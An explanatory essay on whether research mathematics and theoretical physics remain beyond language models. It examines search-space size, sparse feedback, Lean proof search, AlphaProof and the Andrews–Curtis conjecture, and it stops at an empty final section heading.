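# Whether research mathematics and theoretical physics are still out of reach for language models

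## What the claim says and the terms it uses

A large language model is a computer program that writes text after training on a very large amount of human writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Early models were weak at mathematics. In 2021 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tested one of its models on schoolbook word problems, and it scored 55%, against 60% for a group of children aged nine to twelve. Mint, which reported these scores in October 2026, added that until recently people had expected mathematics to be among the last fields AI would transform.

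Many people still believe some version of the claim that research mathematics and theoretical physics are out of reach for language models. They accept that models do well on memorised problems and on those with a clear, familiar structure, such as exam questions. But they argue that at any point in a research problem, there are too many possible next steps for a model to search through them all.

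The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, makes a similar claim. It lists well-posed, exam-style maths and science problems at graduate level among the things most experts agree AI can do. (A problem is well-posed if its statement fixes what would count as a solution.) It lists maths and science problems that need novel insight or "heavy compositional reasoning", roughly the fitting together of many parts, among the things AI cannot do. The report used evidence published before December 2025, and this second entry is now out of date. By December 2026 models had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, meaning problems that no human had solved, and nearly all of a set of unpublished calculations in theoretical physics. The evidence that they can choose good questions, build theories or run research without a fixed goal was much weaker.

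### The argument in five premises

The claim is hard to test as it stands, because it runs several complaints together. Taken apart, it has five premises:

1. Research offers an unmanageable number of possible steps.
2. A model cannot search so many.
3. Feedback is too rare for a model to learn from.
4. Models only recombine what they have seen.
5. Research requires finding the question as well as the answer.

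The following sections test these premises in turn. Different writers have defended different parts of the argument, and some would reject the rest.

Hardly anyone disputes that the number of possible steps is enormous. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) divides mathematical research into discovering patterns, proving theorems and constructing counterexamples, and describes each as a search through a huge set of candidates. But human mathematicians prove theorems despite facing the same set, so its size alone cannot establish the conclusion. The argument also depends on the second premise, that models, unlike people, have no good way to ignore nearly all of the possible steps.

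Yang, Poesia and colleagues (2024) gave a more technical account of the worry about feedback in *Formal Mathematical Reasoning*. They pointed out that a school problem usually ends in a number, which a program can compare with the right answer, while a research problem usually ends in a proof, which even experienced mathematicians can find hard to check. Almost all the problems in the AIME, an American high-school competition, have numerical answers, but none of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions each with a million-dollar prize, does. Yang and colleagues added that advanced mathematics offers little training text, and that for a really new problem the internet has no similar solved problems to learn from. They argued for having computers check the proofs rather than concluding that the task was hopeless.

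*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) goes further, using general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as its test case. When Einstein began, Newton's theory matched observation almost perfectly. The one known anomaly was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an unseen planet they named Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, thinks a language model could plausibly derive the theory if given Einstein's physical assumptions, but does not think it could come up with them itself. Existing research systems do not change this view. According to the summary in The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Sakana's AI Scientist, which automates scientific work, only recombines existing concepts. Zahavy still concedes a good deal, because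 deriving a theory from its assumptions is just the kind of long search that the popular claim rules out.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *the two board problem training environment for research*, makes a similar point about the square root of minus one. Nothing in the arithmetic of ordinary numbers suggests such an object, the intermediate steps towards it give no sign of progress, and humanity took centuries to reach it.

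On finding the question, RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) argues that it is hard to produce an interesting and important result, though fairly easy to produce a correct new one by chaining a few known facts together. Researchers' sense of what is interesting depends partly on taste and fashion. If that is right, this premise differs in kind from the others, because no checker could settle whether a model had met the standard.

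A calculation in theoretical physics can be mathematically sound and still describe nothing real, so a physicist also has to judge which assumptions and approximations fit the world. *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?* (2025) treats this physics-specific reasoning as a separate skill from mathematics. Evidence about how well models write proofs therefore applies only partly to physics.

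### How developers make a language model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word, or a symbol. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in its fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* explains that even a call to an outside program normally has to go through this process. The model writes the call as text, and other software reads it and carries it out.

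The probabilities come from training. The first and most expensive stage is pretraining, in which developers run the model over billions or trillions of examples and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, to make the token that really came next more probable. For a leading model, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate, so the idea that models can only recombine what they have seen is a fair first guess about a model with no other training.

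Leading models are also trained by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and receives a score, and the developers' software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can come from people's preferences or, for mathematics and computer code, from an objective test, such as whether the program runs correctly. Training with an objective test requires a way to recognise a solution, but nobody has to know the solution beforehand.

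A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before it answers. It writes out intermediate steps, tries alternatives and sometimes returns to an earlier step. Test-time compute is the amount of computing power a trained model uses on one problem. An agent is a language model that acts over many steps with tools such as a web browser, a memory or a place to run code. Software passes the result of each action back to the model as text.

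### A small proof, seen as a search

Take the statement that the sum of two even numbers is even. Trying 4 + 6 and 10 + 2 illustrates it, but a proof has to cover every case. In words:

> Let a and b be even. Then a is twice some whole number m, and b is twice some whole number n. So a + b = 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), which is twice a whole number. Hence a + b is even.

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of such an argument. Leonardo de Moura created it at Microsoft Research in 2013, and mathematicians have since built a large shared library of definitions and theorems in it. Translating mathematics into a language of this kind is formalisation. Lean's textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, uses the even-numbers example, and its short proof, with some names changed and spread out so that each line makes one move, looks like this:

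```lean
def EvenNumber (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem sum_is_even (a b : Nat)
    (h1 : EvenNumber a) (h2 : EvenNumber b) :
    EvenNumber (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := h1
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := h2
  refine ⟨m + n, ?_⟩
  rw [hm, hn, Nat.mul_add]
```

Under this definition, n is even if n equals 2 times k for some k. The labels `h1` and `h2` name the two assumptions. Each of the last four lines is a tactic, a small program that changes what remains to be proved.

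| Tactic | What it does | What remains to be proved |
|---|---|---|
| `obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := h1` | names the number m with a = 2m | a + b is even |
| `obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := h2` | names the number n with b = 2n | a + b is even |
| `refine ⟨m + n, ?_⟩` | proposes m + n as half of the sum | a + b = 2(m + n) |
| `rw [hm, hn, Nat.mul_add]` | substitutes and multiplies out | nothing |

Reinforcement learning describes this process in terms of states and actions. The state is the situation at a given moment, and an action is one step, here one tactic. In AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, the state consists of the facts established so far and the goals still open (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, 2025). In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), the state is instead the text of the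 proof so far, and an action adds a tactic to the end of it. Both definitions fit the general picture of proving as a search through states by means of actions, which *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes as the usual one in the field.

The action space is the set of steps a solver could take next, and the branching factor is the number of those steps. In the third tactic, the proof proposes m + n, but it could have proposed m × n, 7, or any of infinitely many other expressions for a whole number. In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) named this infinite action space as one of two main obstacles to machine proof, and gave the choice of such a number as an example. The other obstacle was that a prover has no opponent. A program learning the board game Go can play against itself, but a prover stuck on a hard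 theorem has no obvious supply of easier ones. The researchers thought a naive use of reinforcement learning was unlikely to succeed. A person who knows some algebra would consider m + n and perhaps one or two alternatives. The effective branching factor counts only the steps a solver seriously considers, so it is much smaller here than the full branching factor.

The horizon is the number of steps from the start of a problem to its solution, in this case four, and it depends on what counts as a step. If the same proof is typed one character at a time, the action space is finite, because a keyboard has finitely many characters, but the horizon grows to about eighty. Making the space finite this way does not help much. *Peano* (2022) observes that an untrained agent writing proofs character by character has virtually no chance of ever producing a valid one.

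A policy is the part of a system that assigns a probability to each possible next step. Here it is usually the language model, and a good policy would give m + n most of the probability at the third line. The reward is the training signal that indicates whether an attempt succeeded. In the simplest scheme, a finished proof gets 1 and anything else gets 0. AlphaProof's scheme subtracts one point for every tactic, so the proof above would score −4 and a longer one would score lower, which pushes the system towards short proofs. A reward is sparse when almost every attempt gets none. Suppose an agent proposes 7 at the third line. Lean accepts this because the step is legal, but the remaining goal is now a + b = 14, which is false for most even numbers. The agent can continue indefinitely without finishing the proof or learning where it went wrong.

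A verifier is anything that checks an answer or a step. Lean is an unusually strict one. Many verifiers are other language models, or models that output a score, and *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) warns that these sometimes pass incorrect solutions, which makes generating more attempts less useful. Lean checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to make sure the statement means what it should. If somebody typed 3 instead of 2 in the definition of `EvenNumber`, Lean would accept the same four lines, and the theorem would be about multiples of three.

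### Four meanings of "out of reach"

People who argue about whether research is out of reach for language models are often arguing about different things.

The strongest reading of the claim is that no model has ever solved a research problem. A single solved problem refutes this, no matter how much it cost or how many attempts failed first. The premises about search most naturally support this reading, because if the space were too large to search, models should succeed only by luck.

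A more careful critic might say that no model has solved a research problem without human help. The amount of help varies. Someone may choose a problem that looks ready to be solved, suggest the method, discard failed attempts, or repair the last step of a nearly correct one. Judging this version of the claim requires a record of who did what, which a correct proof does not contain.

Another complaint is that models cannot do it reliably or affordably. Judging this requires the hit rate, meaning the share of attempted problems that were solved, and the price of each solution. If a company announces ten solved problems without saying how many were attempted, it has shown that its models can succeed but not how often. Price also determines who benefits. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, told The Indian Express in October 2026 that companies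 were using millions of dollars' worth of computing on such proofs, and questioned whether ordinary academics would have comparable systems.

Finally, a result can be out of reach because nobody has posed the question. In 1900 no list of open problems included finding a theory in which gravity is the curvature of spacetime. A solver working down the list would never have attempted it, so missing it would not have lowered anyone's success rate. The premise about finding the question applies to such results, and ordinary tests are a poor way to examine it because every test item is a question somebody has already asked.

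## How large the space of possible steps is

A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, and a Go player has about 250. Someone proving a theorem can choose from infinitely many steps, because a step may contain any formula.

*Peano* explains that the number of possible steps is infinite because one line of Lean can contain any whole number or define a new function of any complexity.

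Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022), in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, described why a large space of possible steps is a problem for search methods that come from board games. Their prover had to sample candidate tactics from a language model, and when every sample failed, it had no information about where to sample next. Mistakes also did more harm than in board games. A weak move in chess does not necessarily lose the game, so a program can still learn something by playing on. But a legal tactic often leaves a goal that is impossible to prove, and the prover may waste much of its computation on it. If a tactic splits the goal in two, the prover has to prove both parts.

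On branching factor alone, then, the first premise looks safe. But the branching factor is infinite only under one way of describing a proof.

### Characters, tokens and lemmas

The proof about even numbers took four steps when a step was a tactic and about eighty when it was a character. A solver that writes a proof one byte at a time chooses from at most 256 values at each step, which is about as many options as in Go. A language model writes the same proof in fewer steps, because a token usually covers several characters, but it may have 100,000 tokens to choose from at each step. A mathematician might describe a longer proof as three or four lemmas (intermediate statements proved separately), each chosen from infinitely many possibilities. Bigger steps shorten the horizon but increase the branching factor, so it makes little sense to consider either number alone.

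If each of 1,000 positions can hold any of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^1,000, or 10^5000, possible strings. For comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms.

This figure is a poor measure of difficulty. A 1,000-token letter of complaint is also one of 10^5000 possible strings, and models write such letters easily. Nearly all the strings are gibberish, to which a trained model gives almost no probability. The figure also doesn't account for how many strings would be acceptable. If a proof has 100 places where either of two wordings would do, it already has about 10^30 correct versions. Difficulty depends on the total probability that the solver's policy gives to the correct versions, which can't be found by counting strings.

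### Fifty steps in a row

Suppose a proof needs 50 steps, and a solver gets each one right with probability q, independently of the others. If nobody checks the steps until the end, an attempt succeeds with probability q^50.

Suppose a verifier checks each step before the solver starts the next, and the solver retries a failed step until it succeeds. If each try succeeds with probability q, a step takes 1/q tries on average, and a 50-step proof takes 50/q.

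| q | Chance that an unchecked attempt succeeds | Average number of unchecked attempts needed | Steps written in those attempts | Average number of tries with every step checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 83 | 51 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 194 | 9,700 | 56 |
| 0.5 | 10^-15 | 10^15 | 6 × 10^16 | 100 |

When q falls from 0.99 to 0.9, an unchecked attempt becomes more than 100 times less likely to succeed. With checking, the same fall adds about five tries.

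The gap widens as proofs get longer. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof, made with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and the developers of Lean and its mathematical library independently confirmed that it is correct, according to Vesti.az's *ИИ взялся за математическую загадку, которую не могли решить 167 лет*, which relays a report in The New York Times. If the lines were independent steps and nobody checked them, a solver would have to average no more than one mistake in about 25 million lines to have an even chance of a correct proof.

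Real proofs do not fit either formula exactly. The figure of 50/q assumes that the verifier accepts only right steps, but Lean also accepts legal steps that lead nowhere, such as proposing 7 as half of a + b, and backtracking from them takes extra tries. The figure of q^50 is too pessimistic because it treats any wrong step as fatal, although a solver may notice its mistake and fix it. It also assumes one right way to continue at each point, when there may be several.

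Errors are not independent either. Suppose q is 0.99 on half of all problems and 0.81 on the other half, so that the average is still 0.9. A single unchecked attempt at a random problem now succeeds about 30% of the time, compared with 0.5% before. But each problem in the harder half needs about 38,000 attempts on average, compared with 194 before. And if a model has the same misconception every time it tries a problem, more attempts will not help. Lample and colleagues made a similar independence assumption "for simplicity" in their prover, which estimated the chance of proving a goal by multiplying the estimates for its subgoals.

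Steps also differ in difficulty. Suppose 48 of the 50 are routine, with q at 0.999, and the other two need an idea that the solver has only one time in a hundred. The average q is about 0.96, and if every step had that q, the solver would succeed about one time in eight. The true rate is about one in 10,000, almost entirely because of the two hard steps.

### Steps that introduce something new

The hardest steps in a proof often introduce something that the statement does not mention. This may be a witness, a particular object that shows something exists, such as m + n in the proof about even numbers. It may also be an auxiliary object, such as the extra line usually drawn through one corner of a triangle, parallel to the opposite side, to prove that the angles add up to 180 degrees. Or it may be a lemma. The form of the goal often suggests the routine steps, but it does not provide a list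 of candidate witnesses, auxiliary objects or lemmas.

A counterexample is a witness too, and a recent one shows how short a hard step can be. The Jacobian conjecture, in the general form that dates from 1939, concerns maps that move points around according to polynomial formulas. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches space near each point. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* explains the claim: if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. In July 2026 Alpöge asked Claude Fable 5 about the problem, and the model found a map for which this is false. NDTV's *AI Cracks 87-Year-Old Math Mystery That Had Stumped Mathematicians Since 1939* (2026) reproduces the formula. The map sends the point (x, y, z) to a point with these three coordinates:

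- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere. Yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), as substitution confirms. The map therefore has no inverse, since an inverse would have to send that one point back to all three.

The formula Alpöge posted was 216 characters long. Even with an alphabet of 20 symbols, there are about 10^281 strings of that length, and nothing in the conjecture indicates which to try. According to SciTechDaily, maps that merge points are easy to find, and so are maps with a constant determinant. Mathematicians had failed for decades to find a map with both properties. The result left the two-dimensional version of the conjecture open.

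Logicians call the use of a lemma a cut. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen proved that, in standard logic, a mechanical procedure called cut elimination can turn any proof with cuts into one without them. Every formula in the new proof is a piece of the statement being proved, apart from the terms that the prover substitutes for variables. A solver that looks only for proofs without cuts therefore has far fewer formulas to choose from.

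But removing the lemmas can make the proof much longer. If a first lemma is followed by a chain of twenty more, each of which uses the one before it twice, then the last proof, written out in full, contains the proof of the first lemma 2^20 times, or about a million. In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently showed that for some theorems the growth is even faster, outpacing 2^n, 2^(2^n) and every taller tower of exponentials of fixed height. Some theorems with short proofs therefore have no lemma-free proof that anyone could write down. The only practical way to prove them is with lemmas, even though allowing lemmas creates infinitely many choices at each step.

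In 2022, machine provers were still clearly weak at choosing lemmas. Polu and colleagues found that their models could produce lemmas, but these often took only a few steps to prove and did little to change the structure of the proof. The models usually could not chain more than two or three non-trivial steps.

### A proof language with a finite choice

Researchers can also design a proof language that gives the solver a finite number of options at each step. *Peano* presents a language of the same name in which every step applies one axiom or function to objects the solver already has. The solver can still construct the number 5 from zero, but it has to add one five times. At each step, the solver picks an axiom, software lists every result the axiom can give with the available objects, and the solver picks one. The language also rules out meaningless combinations, such as adding a number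 to a proof.

The tradeoff is that a solver in Peano cannot work backwards from the goal or introduce a lemma in the middle of a proof. Somebody has to state and prove the lemma separately.

The researchers tried Peano on five sections of beginning algebra from Khan Academy, a teaching website. The last section covers equations such as 3x − 1 = 2. Even for x + 1 = 2, an agent choosing steps at random has a chance of only about 10^-12 of producing the shortest solution. If that solution takes nine steps, as the one for x + 1 = 10 does, the agent has about a one in 20 chance of choosing correctly at each step. Those are better odds than picking a particular move at random in chess, but the agent has to choose correctly nine times in a row. The number of possible steps also grows as the proof goes on, because the solver can apply axioms to each new result.

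An agent trained with a standard form of reinforcement learning mastered the first two sections, where solutions take up to six steps, but made almost no progress on the other three. The researchers then let the agent find recurring patterns in its own solutions and turn each into a single new step. For example, a step that simplifies one side of an equation would cut the solution of x + 1 = 10 from nine steps to three. The agent then solved the problems in all five sections. Each new step made the action space larger, but the search became easier because the solutions were shorter.

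### Twelve moves and more than a thousand steps

The Andrews–Curtis conjecture, by contrast, involves very few possible moves but is still extremely hard. J. J. Andrews and M. L. Curtis posed it in 1965, and it was still open in July 2026. It belongs to group theory, but its simplest version works like a puzzle.

The puzzle starts with two words made from the letters x and y and their inverses, written as X and Y. A letter and its inverse cancel when they are next to each other. The solver may add one word, or its inverse, to the end of the other, which gives four moves. The solver may also put a letter at the front of a word and that letter's inverse at the end, which gives eight more. The goal is to reach the pair x and y. If the words are xy and y, one move solves the puzzle, because adding Y to the first word gives xyY, which shrinks to x. The conjecture states that the puzzle has a solution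 for every pair where setting both words equal to 1 forces x and y to equal 1 as well.

The Andrews–Curtis puzzle offers fewer moves at each step than chess. Its 12 moves give about 4 × 10^21 sequences of 20 steps, compared with about 10^31 for the 35 moves in chess. But its solutions can be much longer than a chess game. Shehper, Medina-Mardones and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Math Problems Hard for Reinforcement Learning*, noted that a typical chess game lasts 30 to 40 moves and that the longest professional one lasted 269. The record for Go is 411. Slides from a talk at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, report an Andrews–Curtis solution of 1,546 steps, which a reinforcement-learning agent found.

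| | Options at each step | Steps | Sequences of that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 40 moves by each player | 35 | 80 | 10^123 |
| Go | 250 | 200 | 10^480 |
| The longest solution in the slides | 12 | 1,546 | 10^1668 |
| Text of 1,000 tokens | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10^5000 |

The letter of complaint belongs in the bottom row, so the table is clearly not a ranking by difficulty.

Some puzzles need far more steps than any in the table. Martin Bridson and Boris Lishak proved that, for certain solvable pairs, the number of moves grows faster than exponentially with the length of the words. Shehper and colleagues' rough formula for this growth gives 65,536 moves for words with 13 letters in total, and 2^65,536, a number with almost 20,000 digits, for words with 16. Sergei Gukov, the Caltech mathematician who leads the research, told Scientific American that a path could take millions or even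 billions of steps, and that his group chose the problem for this reason.

Shehper and colleagues tested three methods on 1,190 puzzles from a family that mathematicians had proposed as possible counterexamples. Breadth-first search, which tries all short sequences before any longer one, solved 278. Greedy search, which always continues from the shortest pair of words it has found so far, solved 533. Each search could visit up to a million positions. The third method was a reinforcement-learning agent, a small neural network, not a language model. It solved 431, all of which greedy search also solved.

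That agent could make at most 200 moves per attempt. At first, allowing more moves made the results worse. An agent with 400 moves solved 402 puzzles, and one with 2,000 solved 219, although its training had not yet levelled off. In a long attempt, it is hard to tell which moves were responsible for the result. The researchers then trained an agent that started with 200 moves and gradually got up to 1,200. It solved two puzzles that greedy search had missed, in 205 and 1,085 moves. Many of these moves undid each other, and removing them shortened the solutions to 195 and 381 moves. An agent's solution can therefore be much longer than necessary, and the 1,546 steps in the slides may be too.

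In both puzzles the words had to grow before they could shrink, from 17 letters to 29 in one and from 19 to 30 in the other. Greedy search postpones moves that lengthen the words. How a puzzle looked also didn't indicate how hard it was. One of the two differs by a single letter from a puzzle equivalent to AK(3), a 13-letter pair that is the shortest still unsolved.

Larger moves helped here too. Shehper and colleagues called a bundle of basic moves a supermove and compared it to a lemma. Supermoves from earlier research solve AK(2), a relative of AK(3), in two steps instead of 14 basic moves. But as with cuts, the shorter path requires choosing from infinitely many possible moves. When the researchers gave their agent supermoves taken from its own solutions, it improved only modestly.

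In June 2026 Gukov's group reported a much better choice of supermove in *The Two-Hump Problem* (Fagan, Tarquini and colleagues, 2026). They used substitutions, which insert one word into the other at a point where at least one pair of letters cancels. Two ten-letter words have up to 400 candidate substitutions, compared with 12 basic moves. Yet greedy search with substitutions visited at most 614 positions per puzzle to solve as many puzzles as the old version had solved with a million, making it about 1,600 times more efficient. With a larger budget it solved 640 of the 1,190 puzzles. The best new reinforcement-learning agent solved 610, usually by shorter paths, but it solved none that greedy search had missed.

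Greedy search solved 604 puzzles within 10,000 positions and 36 more within a million, but extending it to ten million solved none of the other 550. AK(3) remained unsolved. Fagan and colleagues describe two groups of puzzles, one easy and one seemingly impossible, with very little between them. This is bad for training, because an agent needs problems that it can solve some of the time.

In *Machine-checkable equivalence certificates at the length-14 Andrews-Curtis frontier* (2026), Carreras, an independent researcher working with AI systems, looked for paths from some of the hard 14-letter puzzles to AK(3) and measured how long the words have to become along the way. For one puzzle, the best path by substitutions passes through words totalling 19 letters. For two others, a search of 13.5 million positions ruled out any substitution path that stays below 27 letters. The first puzzle starts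 with 180 candidate substitutions and the other two with 196 each, so the number of options at the start does not explain the difference.

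## How language models search a space they cannot enumerate

A theorem prover built on a language model samples a few possible steps from the model and searches among those instead of listing them all. Hubert and colleagues set AlphaProof to sample six tactics at a time, so each state in its search starts with at most six branches, even though there are infinitely many possible tactics.

The size of the action space matters much less than the chance that a useful step is among the six sampled. If the policy gives a useful tactic a probability of 0.3, six independent samples include it 88% of the time. If the policy gives it 0.001, they include it about 0.6% of the time. Developers can improve these odds by training the model to make good steps more probable, or by using more test-time compute to draw more samples.

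### Learning from successful searches

Expert iteration trains a model on its own successful proofs. The model tries to prove a large set of statements, which don't need to have known proofs. Lean checks the attempts, and the researchers retrain the model on the proofs that pass. They then repeat the process with the improved model.

Polu and colleagues ran this loop in 2022 on about 25,000 statements from Lean's mathematical library. At each goal, the search sampled eight tactics, then continued from the open goal that seemed to have the shortest proof. Over eight rounds, the share of held-out library theorems that the model proved in a single attempt rose from 56.3% to 62.6%. By the end, the model had produced more than 90% of its training data.

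A second experiment was more revealing. The researchers generated 5,600 inequalities in seven grades of difficulty, and supplied sample proofs only for 100 separate easy ones. They then compared expert iteration with drawing more and more proofs from a model that they did not retrain. On the 800 inequalities of the hardest grade, the fixed model never succeeded. The retrained model proved six. Six out of 800 is a poor score, but it means that a problem can be beyond a model's search today and within it after the model has trained on easier ones. (Researchers dispute whether such training adds new abilities or makes old ones more reliable.)

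These were still the models that could rarely chain more than two or three non-trivial steps. Lample and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tried to reach longer proofs in the same year with a better search method, HyperTree Proof Search. It uses a policy to propose tactics and a second model, the critic, to estimate the probability that a goal can be proved. The search repeats three stages:

1. Selection. Starting from the theorem, the software follows the most promising tactic at each goal. If a tactic leaves two subgoals, it follows both, until it reaches goals it has not yet explored.
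2. Expansion. The policy proposes tactics for each of those goals, and the proof checker throws out the illegal ones.
3. Back-propagation. The critic scores the new goals, and the software passes the scores back up to the theorem, multiplying them wherever a tactic left several subgoals.

If a tactic leaves one subgoal with a score of 0.9 and another with 0.1, the tactic scores 0.09, the product of the two. An easy subgoal therefore does little to make up for a nearly hopeless one, and the search turns to other tactics.

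The researchers trained the model only on simpler, randomly generated statements, then tested it on 160 textbook identities, such as formulas for sin(4x). The model proved 91.3% of them when it kept learning from its searches, but no more than 36% without that learning, even with a similar number of attempts. One proof had 117 steps, but each applied a small rule, such as rewriting A + B as B + A, so this doesn't contradict the limit of two or three non-trivial steps. The gain was modest on competition problems in Lean, where the new prover solved 41.0% with 64 attempts per problem, compared with 36.6% for Polu and colleagues' model.

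### How AlphaProof chooses a step

AlphaProof combined these ideas on a much larger scale. In summer 2024, Google DeepMind used it to solve three of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and Hubert and colleagues published the full method in 2025. Its neural network has 3 billion weights. For any state in Lean, the network outputs tactics to try and an estimate of how many more tactics the proof needs.

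The search is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the strongest Go programs of the 2010s. It builds a tree of states through thousands of short passes, known as simulations. Each simulation starts at the theorem and moves down the tree, choosing at every state s the tactic a with the highest value of

> Q(s, a) + c(s) × π(a | s)^(1/τ) × √N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1)

The first term, Q, is higher when fewer tactics seem to be needed to finish the proof. If the proof seems to need n more tactics, starting with a, then Q is 0.99^(n−1). The second term favours tactics that the search has tried less often. N(s, a) is the number of times it has tried a at state s, and N(s) is the total over all tactics at s. π(a | s) is the probability that the policy assigns to a, and c(s) is a factor that grows slowly with the number of visits.

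Suppose the search has made 100 choices at a state. It has tried tactic A 90 times, and A seems to need 10 tactics, so its Q is 0.914. It has tried tactic B only twice, and B seems to need 20, so its Q is 0.826. With the published settings, the second term adds less than 0.01 to A's Q and about 0.1 to B's, so the search tries B next. If B looks no better afterwards, its total falls below A's and the search returns to A.

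When a simulation reaches an unexplored state, the policy samples six tactics. Lean runs them, and the software drops the illegal ones and merges those that lead to the same state. The network estimates how far the new state is from a finished proof, and the search uses that estimate to update the values along the path.

Under the published settings, the policy affects the search mainly by determining which six tactics enter the tree at a state. Once they are in the tree, the formula treats likely and unlikely tactics almost alike, because the exponent 1/τ is 1/200, which turns a probability of 0.5 into 0.997 and a probability of 0.001 into 0.966. The software can add six more tactics at a state that is visited often, but under these settings that first happens after about 2,150 visits, so AlphaProof's effective branching factor is six or less at almost every state.

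HyperTree Proof Search scores a group of subgoals by multiplying their individual scores. AlphaProof instead gives the group the value of its hardest subgoal, and it tends to work on that subgoal first. A tactic that leaves subgoals needing 2 and 12 steps therefore counts as 12 steps from the end, while one that leaves two subgoals needing 7 steps each counts as 7. This encourages AlphaProof to split problems evenly.

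Unlike a chess program, which cannot take back a move it has played, AlphaProof can return to any state in its tree and try a different tactic, so a bad tactic wastes only the time spent on it.

### Eighty million practice problems

These searches don't work with a bad policy. AlphaProof's network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then on 300,000 steps from human proofs in Lean. Reinforcement learning required far more problems than people had formalised, so Hubert and colleagues used a version of Google's Gemini to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, often in several ways, which gave them 80 million formal statements.

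Many of the translations were wrong. On a sample of 50 Olympiad problems, the translator's first try was right 60% of the time. The errors did limited harm, because AlphaProof could still work on a mistranslated problem. The software randomly assigned AlphaProof to prove or disprove a statement, and Lean checked the result in both cases. The software chose new statements, and those AlphaProof had solved in only some recent attempts, more often than statements AlphaProof always or never solved.

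Training greatly reduced the amount of search needed. The final version solved about 30% of a set of past Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations each, while earlier versions solved fewer even with vastly more simulations. The problems and the action space had stayed the same and only the network had changed, which is strong evidence that a prover does not have to get through some fixed, enormous number of possibilities.

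For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains on the problem it is trying to solve. Gemini writes simpler cases, generalisations, possible lemmas and analogous statements, providing the supply of easier problems that Polu and colleagues found missing. Software makes further small changes, bringing the total to hundreds of thousands of variants of a single problem. AlphaProof then runs its usual training loop on the variants and the original, which specialises its network for that problem. This process took two to three days for each of the three Olympiad solutions in 2024.

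The table shows how the share of problems solved grew with the computing power used on each problem. A TPU is one of Google's AI chips. The Putnam is a competition for American and Canadian undergraduates.

| Computing power per problem | Olympiad algebra | Olympiad number theory | Olympiad combinatorics | All Olympiad problems tested | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
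| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Computing power grows 360,000-fold from the first row to the last. AlphaProof's success rate nearly doubles in number theory, from 39% to 76%. It also nearly doubles in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging, but the system still fails on four out of five of those problems. Extra computing power helped most where the system was already fairly good.

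### Searching in ordinary language

Reasoning models do much the same thing without a tree. They search within one long text, dropping a failed idea and returning to an earlier line of reasoning instead of moving to another branch.

Ordinary language lets the model take steps of any size, from a line of algebra to a plan for the whole proof, and it covers mathematics that nobody has formalised, but Lean no longer checks each step. In many systems, the model or a fresh copy of it looks for gaps in a draft instead, and the model then revises it. Aletheia, an agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, uses separate components to generate, verify and revise drafts in a loop.

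OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. According to Hubert and colleagues, both models' success grew with the logarithm of computing power, in training and at test time. This means that each doubling of computing power adds about the same number of percentage points, and each further point takes more computing power than the last.

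In 2025 an OpenAI model reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad without using Lean. Its developers, Alex Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown, discussed it in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. The interviewer noted that a year earlier models had reasoned about a problem for about six seconds, and that this one could continue for about 100 minutes. The team had also trained it on tasks whose results are hard to verify, and ran many lines of work in parallel. The model still failed on the last problem, in combinatorics. The team used a lot of computing power on it, but the model's final output was that it had no answer. Wei thought that combinatorics often needs a leap of insight, and that models were better at problems made up of many smaller steps.

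### When more attempts stop helping

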